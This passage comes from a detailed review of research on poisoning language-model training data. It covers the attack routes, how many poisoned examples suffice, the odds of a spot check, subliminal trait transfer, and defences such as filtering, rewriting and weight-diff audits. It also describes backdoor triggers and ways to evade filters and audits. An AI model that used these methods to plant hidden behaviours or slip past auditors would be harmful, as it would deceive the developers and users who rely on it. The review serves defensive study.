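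The attack was much weaker with DPO. With 10% poison, the model gave the poisoned answer to 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but KTO reached 51% to 65% on the same two-option test. These results don't support the conclusion that the choice of training method makes little difference.

Hillel and colleagues also tried the first step of the attack on GPT-5, a much more capable OpenAI model. GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of 150 attempts, so a strong commercial model can supply answers for an attacker to upvote. But the team could not train GPT-5 on the votes, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have protections they couldn't test.

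### Public datasets

Someone who publishes a dataset can write both the prompts and the answers, and some developers use public datasets almost unchanged. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this route in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, using Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks that invites contributions from anyone. They fine-tuned T5-based models with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

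In the first attack, the models learned to classify any text that mentioned a particular name as positive. The team trained them on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread the poisoned examples over five of these. It then tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as judging reviews or detecting hate speech, using negative texts with the name inserted.

With 100 poisoned examples in its training data, about 2% of the total, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. The examples had false labels, such as "positive" on a hostile review, so a careful reader could have caught them.

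The team then used only correctly labelled examples, choosing positive texts that mentioned the name repeatedly but that another model rated as negative. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. This version is more worrying for developers who discard the published answers and have a model write new ones, because that would correct false labels but would probably leave correct ones unchanged.

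A second attack was meant to make the models fail at any task involving the name, including translation and summarising. The training data covered 756 tasks, and in the poisoned examples the answer was just the name. When the name appeared in a new task, scores fell by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned models often wrote only a character or two.

The second attack depended on poisoning a variety of tasks. When the team put 756 poisoned examples into just two tasks, scores fell by only 10.6 points. A contributor who can submit to only one part of a large collection might therefore do very little damage.

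Larger models were more vulnerable to the first attack but not to the second. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the largest model lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9.

Wan and colleagues also tested three defences against the first attack. One removed the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose answers the model predicted worst. The others trained the model for less time or at a lower learning rate, because it learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary examples. All three helped, but each also made the model less accurate:

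| Defence | Misclassified texts | Drop in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes over the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

The filter caught only half the poison, and its performance depended heavily on how long the model used to rank examples had trained. That model had made two passes over the data. With a model that had made six, the team would have had to delete 53.2% of the dataset to catch the same share, because the model would have learned the poison too. A developer also has to decide whether to accept these drawbacks without knowing if the dataset contains any poison.

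### Text written by other models

If someone has poisoned the model that writes a developer's SFT answers, those answers might carry the poison into the model trained on them. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They poisoned 2% of its SFT data, had it answer ordinary prompts, and counted how many answers contained the poison.

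The standard backdoor attacks succeeded in up to 100% of tests on the poisoned model, but at most 0.45% of the model's answers to ordinary prompts contained the planted content. Across all standard attacks, the highest share was 1.1%, for one that planted a false fact.

This is mostly because the poisoned model shows the planted behaviour only when the trigger or topic comes up, and at most 0.24% of the prompts in the public datasets the team examined were related to the poison. Putting more poison into the first model wouldn't help the attacker, who still wouldn't control the prompts. This is reassuring for developers who use other companies' models to write their data.

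Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to get around this protection. They inserted the planted text into answers to ordinary questions rather than adding separate poisoned examples, and chose points where many continuations were plausible. The model learned to insert the text into unrelated answers. In 13 of 15 combinations of backdoor method and goal, more than half of the new answers contained the planted text.

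The new attack made many of the backdoors less reliable in the first model. The success rate of one backdoor, which made the model respond negatively, fell from 99.5% to 56.6% of triggered tests. Splitting the poison evenly between the ordinary method and the new one mostly restored the success rate while still spreading the text. The paper reports that models trained on the contaminated answers became about as vulnerable as the first model.

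An attack that spreads this widely is also easy to notice. If half of a model's answers contained praise for pear cake, someone who read ten of them would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it. To avoid notice, the attacker would need to make the planted text appear in far fewer answers, or choose text that looked unremarkable in any answer.

Ordinary backdoors might spread better if the attacker could also choose some of the prompts. Liang and colleagues assume the attacker can't, but some developers, including NVIDIA, use prompts from the public. An attacker would need access to two separate parts of the supply chain to exploit this, and Liang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

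### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Developers can also get RLVR tasks from outside. For instance, most of the prompts in Olmo 3's RLVR stage came from datasets that other groups had released. Whoever writes a task can't write the model's answer, but they control the prompt and the automatic check, which gives them more control than a chatbot user gets by voting.

An execution check, like the one the faulty *Arctic-SWE* tasks passed, might not catch such a task, because its author could also supply a known fix that contains the unsafe behaviour.

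The argument about RLVR tasks has less experimental support than the other arguments here. None of the four teams above poisoned such tasks, and Hu and colleagues kept theirs clean. These experiments therefore don't show how many malicious tasks an attacker would need, or whether the behaviour would carry over to ordinary use.

### Getting the poison into the data

The main objection to this case is that the experiments assume the attacker already has access. The researchers altered the datasets themselves or simulated a user's votes. They didn't apply for jobs with a data vendor, submit poison to a dataset's maintainers or try to get it past a commercial developer's filters. Their results show what poison can do once it is in a dataset, but not how often an attacker could get it there or whether anyone has done so to a major developer.

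The datasets were also much smaller than those in current recipes. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 examples, but these were 2% of the training data in their first attack. In Olmo 3's SFT dataset, 2% would be 45,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% of the judgments, and Hillel and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in most of their experiments. These shares would be very hard to reach in a large commercial dataset, so the risk depends heavily on whether a fixed number of examples is enough regardless of the dataset's size.

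Older results may not apply to current models either. The largest model any of these four teams poisoned had 13 billion parameters. The T5 and Llama 2 experiments date from 2023, and even the 2025 experiments on poisoned votes and model-written answers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In 2026, Li and colleagues retested several other fine-tuning attacks on newer open models, with widely varying results. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had less effect than on earlier models. A backdoor that had reportedly spread between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. But some entirely harmless training examples weakened the safety behaviour of models that already followed instructions. An attack's success on an old model or failure on a small one is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a new model.

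A developer could test whether attackers can get examples into post-training data. It could have a few people join a vendor's ordinary workforce and submit examples of a harmless planted behaviour, without telling the reviewers. It could then count how many reached the final dataset. Neither side has this evidence yet.

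## How many poisoned examples an attack needs and how likely a spot check is to find one

If a poisoning attack needs a fixed share of the training data, a larger dataset is harder to poison because the attacker must supply more examples. If the pear-cake enthusiast has to supply 0.1% of all documents, that means 3.9 million pages in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and twice as many if the developer doubles the corpus. But if the attack needs 250 pages whatever the size of the corpus, adding clean text gives no protection. The question of whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of examples also arises for curated data.

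### Counting poison in pre-training

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, the team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. With three random seeds for each setting, this made 72 models.

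The planted behaviour was producing gibberish, as in the first attack by Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

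With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny and shrinking share of the text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
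| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but both learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents. The team tested only three amounts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents.

Model size and dataset size grew together in most of these runs, so clean text might not dilute the poison at all, or larger models might offset the dilution by learning more from each example. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text distinguish between these explanations, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because developers usually increase model size and dataset size together.

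In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested dilution more directly by resuming the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They added poisoned examples that taught the model to switch from English to German, at rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update). All three copies learned the behaviour after about four batches of pure poison, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

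Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The behaviours differ, but how densely the poison is packed into batches probably matters too. When the team put more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so extra poisoned examples in the same batch help less. Poison from the web would normally be spread thinly across batches, which helps the attacker.

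Olmo 3's corpus is about 23 times the size of the largest dataset in these experiments. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same at that size, one in 15 million would be enough to make the model produce gibberish. This is an extrapolation, but the increase is about as large as the one from the 600-million-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter model, and the number needed did not change between those two.

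An attack that needs a constant number of poisoned examples may still need many of them. When Hu and colleagues planted an exact command in an agent, 2,500 poisoned documents produced only a weak backdoor. It is still unclear whether harder behaviours also need a fixed but larger number of examples, and Souly and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

The results from the 72 models also don't show that a backdoor from 250 documents would persist in a finished chatbot, because the team tested the models without any post-training. Yet Hu and colleagues cite the work as showing that poisoned behaviour survives SFT and DPO, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* lists it among studies of behaviour that can survive safety training. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess persistence through realistic post-training, and a small simulation in their appendix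 suggests that post-training would remove the backdoor. The results about counts and persistence come from different experiments, so combining them does not support the claim that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot.

### Counting poison in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to curated data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and took the median of five runs per setting. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

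The team summarised the results with a fitted equation, ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives these requirements:

| Size of dataset | Poisoned examples needed | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | about 32 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | about 34 | 0.03% |

If the share of poisoned examples determined the outcome, the attack in the last row would need about 3,000 of them. The exact figures are tentative because, as the team warns, other equations could fit the same results.

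The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German when the trigger appeared. The ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The fitted equation for this model gives 32 to 37, probably because the published version rounds one of its constants heavily. Many of the largest runs used only one seed because OpenAI charges for fine-tuning.

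Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The position of the poisoned examples also mattered, and the attack on Llama mostly failed when the team put them all at the end and lowered the learning rate steadily during training. An attacker who contributes to a dataset controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the examples, but developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples out.

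The Llama experiment has a weakness as a test of dilution. Each poisoned example came with exactly one clean example of the model refusing a harmful request, and all the other clean data was harmless instructions. Real safety data might contain thousands of refusals. The GPT-3.5 experiment is a more convincing test because its clean data was ordinary questions with English answers, the behaviour the poison was meant to change.

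These results suggest that fine-tuning attacks may not need the large percentages of poisoned data used in earlier work. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training attacks did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The attack by Wan and colleagues, which worked with 100 poisoned examples out of about 5,000, might therefore need about 100 in a dataset of any size. It is still unclear whether the same is true of RLHF, because the newer experiments covered only SFT.

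### When clean data changes the outcome

Dilution protects against poison meant to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured how much poisoned text raised a model's perplexity on clean text, and found that the increase roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model and its training. If a were 1, making the corpus ten times larger with the same amount of poison would reduce the damage to a tenth. An attacker who wants to cause this general damage therefore needs to poison a substantial share of the corpus, unlike one who wants to plant a simple response to a trigger.

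Adding clean data can also make an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

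The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, also without clean data, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attribute the change to the task and learn nothing about the name. The clean lists show the task without the name and without the change, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simplified model predicts how much of the behaviour will appear:

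L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a is the resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c is the resistance to linking it with the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

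The number of poisoned examples still limits the attack, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data the developer adds. For 500 poisoned examples, that limit is 0.25. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour from about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the effect again.

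The effect also appeared in a few other settings, including a small image classifier, but the language models in the study had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team didn't test pre-training. Clean data doesn't always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar earlier experiment in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples nearly eliminated the effect. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone may still find nothing wrong, because the behaviour may appear only when the batch is combined with similar clean data.

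### Larger models

A fixed number of poisoned examples could work at every scale if larger models learn more from each one. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and each model trained on it five times.

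The team used three kinds of poison and scored each model before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how much more of the planted behaviour a model would learn if it had ten times as many parameters, assuming the published regression uses natural logarithms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

| Poison | Range of scores | Extra score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
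|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| One-sided political commentary | −1 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The trend is fairly clear for the first two and inconclusive for the code backdoor. Google's Gemma 2 family is an exception. Its larger models learned less from the poison, perhaps because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend for code becomes statistically significant after most passes over the data, but Bowen and colleagues singled out that family only after seeing the results.

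Every dataset was the same size, so this experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. But it makes the pre-training result easier to understand. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, they can pick up a backdoor despite reading much more clean text.

The political commentary represents a case with no attacker. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that asks for a balanced collection of articles to fine-tune a news-editing model, but gets articles that mostly take one side on certain issues. To simulate this, they had a model answer questions about Joe Biden critically, in the style of a Fox News presenter, and mixed the answers with passages from books. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias on questions that were not in the training data.

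A reviewer who read one of these answers would see an ordinary opinion. But the collection contains no opposing opinions, and to notice that, the reviewer would have to sort the examples by topic and compare them. Checking examples one at a time would not be enough, even in a small dataset.

### The odds of a spot check

Suppose a developer reads a random sample of a dataset to look for poison. Let f be the share of items that are poisoned, d the chance that a reviewer recognises a poisoned item on reading it, and k the number of items in the sample. Each item has a chance of f × d of being poison that the reviewer recognises. The chance that this happens at least once in the sample is

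1 − (1 − fd)^k

The next table assumes 250 poisoned items and a sample of 1,000 items. The bottom row is for a corpus of 260 billion tokens, like the largest one in the pre-training experiments, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Chance if reviewers recognise all poison (d = 1) | Chance if they recognise a tenth (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples | 1 in 400 | 92% | 22% |
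| 2.25 million examples (Olmo 3's SFT data) | 1 in 9,000 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 260 million web documents | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If anyone reading a poisoned example would recognise it, a spot check will usually find one in the smallest dataset but almost never in the web corpus. This is the best argument for the safety of curated data. But Olmo 3's SFT data is also curated, and it is large enough that the same check would miss the poison about nine times in ten.

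The first row may also overstate the defender's chances, because fine-tuning attacks can work with far fewer than 250 examples. With 90 poisoned examples among 100,000, which was enough for the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the chance of finding at least one falls to 59% if reviewers recognise every poisoned example they see and 9% if they recognise a tenth of them.

The result depends on f and d only through their product. Poison that reviewers recognise one time in ten is therefore as hard to find as obvious poison in a dataset ten times larger with the same number of poisoned examples. A small dataset helps the defender less when d is low, and an attacker can lower d by writing subtler poison, without needing more access.

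A developer can compensate by reading more items. A 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned item requires a sample of about 3/(fd). In the dataset of 100,000, that is 1,200 items if d is 1 and 12,000 if d is 0.1. In the web corpus, it is about 3.1 million items even if d is 1. At one minute per item, one person could read the whole smaller dataset in about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. The web corpus would take 4.3 million hours, or more than 2,000 working years.

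Reviewers who read the whole of the smaller dataset could still miss all the poison, because whatever makes them miss one item will probably make them miss the rest. Someone who sees nothing odd in one mention of pear cake after Little Wenbury will probably see nothing odd in the other 249. If each item were a separate chance to notice something, reviewers who recognised only a tenth of the poison would have less than a one in a billion chance of missing all 250 items. But if d is low because nobody knows what to look for, reading more of the data barely helps.

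After finding one poisoned item, the developer still has to remove enough of the others to stop the attack. In the pre-training experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work and 100 were not. To get down to 100, a filter would have to remove 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 96% of 2,500, or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which is true if the attacker can supply far more documents than the attack needs.

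Developers of web corpora have the advantage that they can delete flagged documents without checking them. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag 260,000 in the web corpus, too many for people to check, but the developer could delete them all and lose very little. Deleting is harder when the data belongs to a customer. OpenAI screens the datasets that customers upload for fine-tuning some of its models, and it rejected only one of the poisoned datasets that Bowen and colleagues uploaded. The researchers suspect that the screening tolerates a few harmful examples in each dataset because a stricter limit would turn away too many honest customers. If so, an attacker could avoid rejection by adding more clean data, and the experiments on poison counts suggest that this would do little to weaken the attack.

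## Whether inspection can recognise poisoned data

Reading a whole dataset stops an attack only if the poisoned examples look different from the clean ones. Experiments suggest that a reviewer's chance of recognising poison, d in the spot-check formula, is close to 1 for some kinds of poison and close to 0 for others.

### What inspection catches

Many attacks use poison that is easy to recognise. Gibberish stands out because a language model gives it a very low probability, and a safety classifier can pick out answers that help with a crime. A simple word count reveals a strange string that appears in hundreds of unrelated examples.

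Before testing its own attack, *Phantom Transfer* tried two filters on a published backdoor dataset that used an odd word as its trigger. One filter compared how often each word appeared in the suspect dataset and in an ordinary one. The other was a language model that read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes and removed every example that matched them. Both filters found all the poison. The language model also flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger, but those contained bad answers too.

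The language model detected subtler poison when the team described the attack to it. It flagged every example in a dataset about Adolf Hitler that gave models his persona, and every example in a dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word count had found nothing. In another test, a stronger model picked out all 1,035 answers that hid a code in their wording when they were mixed with 1,035 ordinary answers. However, the team had given it the codebook, which a real developer would not have.

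Developers have an advantage because the attacker has to submit the poison before seeing how they will check it, and usually can't revise it afterwards. Developers can run several filters, keep the data, and search it again when someone publishes a new attack. This advantage is smaller if the filters are public, and it helps little if the poison has no feature that a filter could find.

### Poison that looks like ordinary work

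Poisoned data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied attacks triggered by a type of task rather than a specific phrase. For example, someone who wanted to promote pear cake could submit a few poems that mention it, so that the model brings it up whenever a user asks for a poem. Those poems would contain nothing for a safety classifier to flag.

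The team fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The planted content was an animal, a place, a person's name or a year. On the poem task, the average success rate over 16 versions of the attack was 38.8%, and for 11 of the 12 models the most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time. The planted content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

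PoisonForge, a benchmark of attacks, describes its poisoned examples as "indistinguishable from benign instruction and response pairs", which seems too strong. When the attack planted one fixed word, the poisoned examples printed it in capitals. Examples that mentioned the planted content five times worked about twice as well as those that mentioned it once. A reader might well notice ten poems that each put PEAR CAKE in capitals five times. PoisonForge leaves the testing of defences to future work.

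Other versions would be harder to trace. In one, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models trained on them produced an average of 39 different years. Of the years in their answers, 82% had never appeared in the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues similarly report in *Winter Soldier* (2026) that a planted response need not appear in the training corpus. A developer could therefore know exactly what the model was doing wrong and still not find it by searching the data.

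The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. The learning rate may explain part of this gap, because it was ten times higher with LoRA. Full fine-tuning is still not a reliable defence. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports later experiments with full fine-tuning on 72 poisoned models. The attack reached a 60% success rate in 16 of them, all trained at the higher learning rate.

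Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to predict only the answers. A simpler defence is to train it to predict the prompts as well. PoisonForge reports that this lowered the average attack success rate across three models from 38.6% to 17.7%. A developer can do this without knowing anything about the attack.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it, unlike a poisoned poem that mentions pear cake. *Phantom Transfer* gives the example of a model that became fond of owls after training on strings of random numbers from another model that already liked owls. A reviewer would see only numbers in that data, and also in the lists that Clarke and colleagues used to pass on a habit of answering in German.

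The original effect depended on the two models sharing a base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. One hypothesis is that models with the same starting point share accidental links between unrelated tokens, so training one model on the other's numbers also changes what it outputs about owls. An attacker would then need to generate the data with a model closely related to the one the developer is going to train.

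*Phantom Transfer* reports an attack without this restriction. Its poisoned datasets looked like ordinary instructions and answers, but they made models from several companies favour a chosen person, country or religion. The team measured this by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

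The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, although one appears to be a control that deletes a random tenth of the examples. The table compares that control with two of the strongest defences. Each figure is the attack's average success rate over four targets.

| Treatment of the data | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a random tenth (control) | 57% | 60% |
| Delete what a fully informed language model flags | 52% | 50% |
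| Have another model paraphrase every answer | 39% | 33% |

The informed language model was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples in any poisoned dataset. Similar filters flagged about as many in clean data. So d was close to zero for this model, even with information that a real developer would lack.

The paper describes the reductions from both defences as marginal. That fits the informed filter but not paraphrasing, which nearly halved the average success rate for GPT-4.1 mini. With paraphrasing, the rate fell from 78% to 24% for one target but rose from 36% to 52% for another, so individual results are noisy. Paraphrasing seems to weaken the attack without reliably stopping it.

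The team also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison. It sorted examples into five classes with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Deleting the examples it flagged stopped the attack for one target, but the attack still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time for the other three.

The attack is less practical for someone who contributes a few examples to a large collection. The datasets in the main experiments contained only poisoned examples. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The most plausible attacker is therefore someone who supplies a whole dataset.

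In three further models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the model and the target. The authors saw nothing wrong in the samples they read, but they did not formally test whether other people would notice a problem.

### Rewriting the data before training

Paraphrasing changes the wording of an answer but is meant to keep its content. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a version that is also meant to remove harmful content. For each training example, software finds the most similar examples in a trusted collection. A language model then rewrites the training example, using the trusted ones as a guide to harmless text on the subject.

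The developer needs a reference collection free of poison, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The team used UltraFeedback, which is itself a public dataset, so a developer using the same method would have to check the reference collection for poison first.

Halloran and Bhatt tested the method on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five known backdoor attacks that make models comply with harmful requests. Rewriting with the trusted examples reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without them reduced it to 40.2%, so most of the benefit came from rewriting alone.

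The trusted examples mattered more in a test without a trigger, where 2% of the 5,000 training examples were malicious and made models less safe in general. The figures are the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | Before poisoning | Poisoned | Simple paraphrase | Rewritten with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
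| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing didn't help the Llama models at all. Even with trusted examples, they remained far less safe than before the attack. The method has fairly low overhead, however. In one timed test, it made the whole process of rewriting, training and answering 38.5% longer. Rewriting a clean dataset did not reduce the models' average scores on seven benchmarks.

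All of these attacks planted harmful compliance, which the rewriter was instructed to remove. The results provide little evidence about a poem that mentions pear cake, because a good rewrite would probably keep that detail, just as most product claims survived when Graf and colleagues rewrote web pages. Nobody has reported testing the trusted-example method against poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*.

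### Looking for the effects in the model

Even if the poison is invisible in the data, its effects may be visible in the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* tested this by asking poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. Another model judged that something was wrong in 100% of these tests, but also in 30% of the same tests on an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well when the attack used a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

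*Localize-and-Detect* offers a more systematic audit for attacks like those in PoisonForge. The auditor doesn't need to see the training data or know what the attacker planted, but must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model and see the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives both models the same text and compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, at each position:

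D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

D is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability and about 0.69 if they have no possible tokens in common. If the base model gives "apple" a probability of 90% and "pear" 10%, while the fine-tuned model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 0.37. The audit averages D over many prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

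Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so in a second step the audit examines what the models write. It collects 90 answers per task from each model and reports poisoning if a phrase of up to six words appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, varying the task, the planted content and the number of poisoned examples. The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. Among the 53 Llama models with an attack success rate of at least 60%, the audit identified the right task for 45. This result is partly true by definition, because the team used 60% both to define a successful attack and to decide when to report one. The audit also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write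 "make sure" in its summaries of conversations.

The audit's main weakness is its dependence on a list of tasks. When the team removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. More varied training data also made the poisoned task harder to find. The audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 models with 20 ordinary training tasks, but for at most two with 40 or 100. Examining ten tasks per model instead of three brought this back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much answer generation.

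An attacker can also evade the second step. One attack used several names for the planted content so that no single phrase appeared often enough to stand out. Another planted the word "Birds" in poems, where the base model already used it.

An auditor with both models' weights can compare them directly. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions of change, and translated each into a ranked list of words. A model that had learned to recommend pear cake should have "pear" near the top of its lists. They also tried methods that compare the models' internal activations or outputs on ordinary text.

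The team planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. The behaviours included a hostile fixed reply, unprompted remarks about whales, and compliance with harmful requests. Some triggers were rare strings and others were topics. The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word naming the behaviour in its top ten out of 72,558 words in 11 of 12 tests.

An auditor can produce the word lists without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. But Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the right word in advance to score the lists, and they say their score is not a detector. A real auditor would have to read the lists and decide what looked suspicious. That might be easy for one whale backdoor, whose list started with "whale" followed by words like "the" and "for". It was harder for harmful compliance. In one version, a control model that had learned to refuse the same requests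 produced refusal words just as high in its list, so the comparison had detected a change in how the model refused, not a backdoor.

No single detection method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor. Training the model further not to mention the planted words hid most of the backdoors from the comparisons of outputs and activations, and rearranging the model's internal units hid one from the comparison of weights. Both require control over the training or the weights, so someone who can only contribute examples couldn't use them.

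The amount of poison is a bigger limitation for data poisoning. Poison made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these tests, compared with about 1% in PoisonForge. With as little poison as in PoisonForge, the main directions of change might describe only the legitimate training, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

Comparisons with a base model are also poorly suited to detecting poison from the web, because the base model already contains any behaviour the attacker planted during pre-training. Fine-tuning could still make that behaviour more visible, as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, but the audit would treat anything the base model already did as normal.

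### What provenance adds

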